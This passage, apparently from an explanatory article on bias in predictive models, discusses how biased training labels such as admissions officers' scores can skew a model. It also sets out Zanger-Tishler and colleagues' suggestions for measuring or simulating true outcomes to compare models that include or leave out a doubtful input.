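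This was a favourable test because the admissions officers whose scores served as the truth relied on much the same criteria as the list, and the artificial bias depended only on gender. Real bias could also affect the weight given to a legitimate criterion. For example, if women do more public service and officers undervalue women, a model could learn to undervalue public service. Building the list also takes time and expertise, and leaving out group membership would prevent the kind of correction that helped in the colorectal cancer study.

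Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small part of the population. The sample may be too small to train a model, but a developer can use it to help compare models with and without a doubtful input. If this is impossible, they recommend simulating the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the best choice of inputs stays the same.
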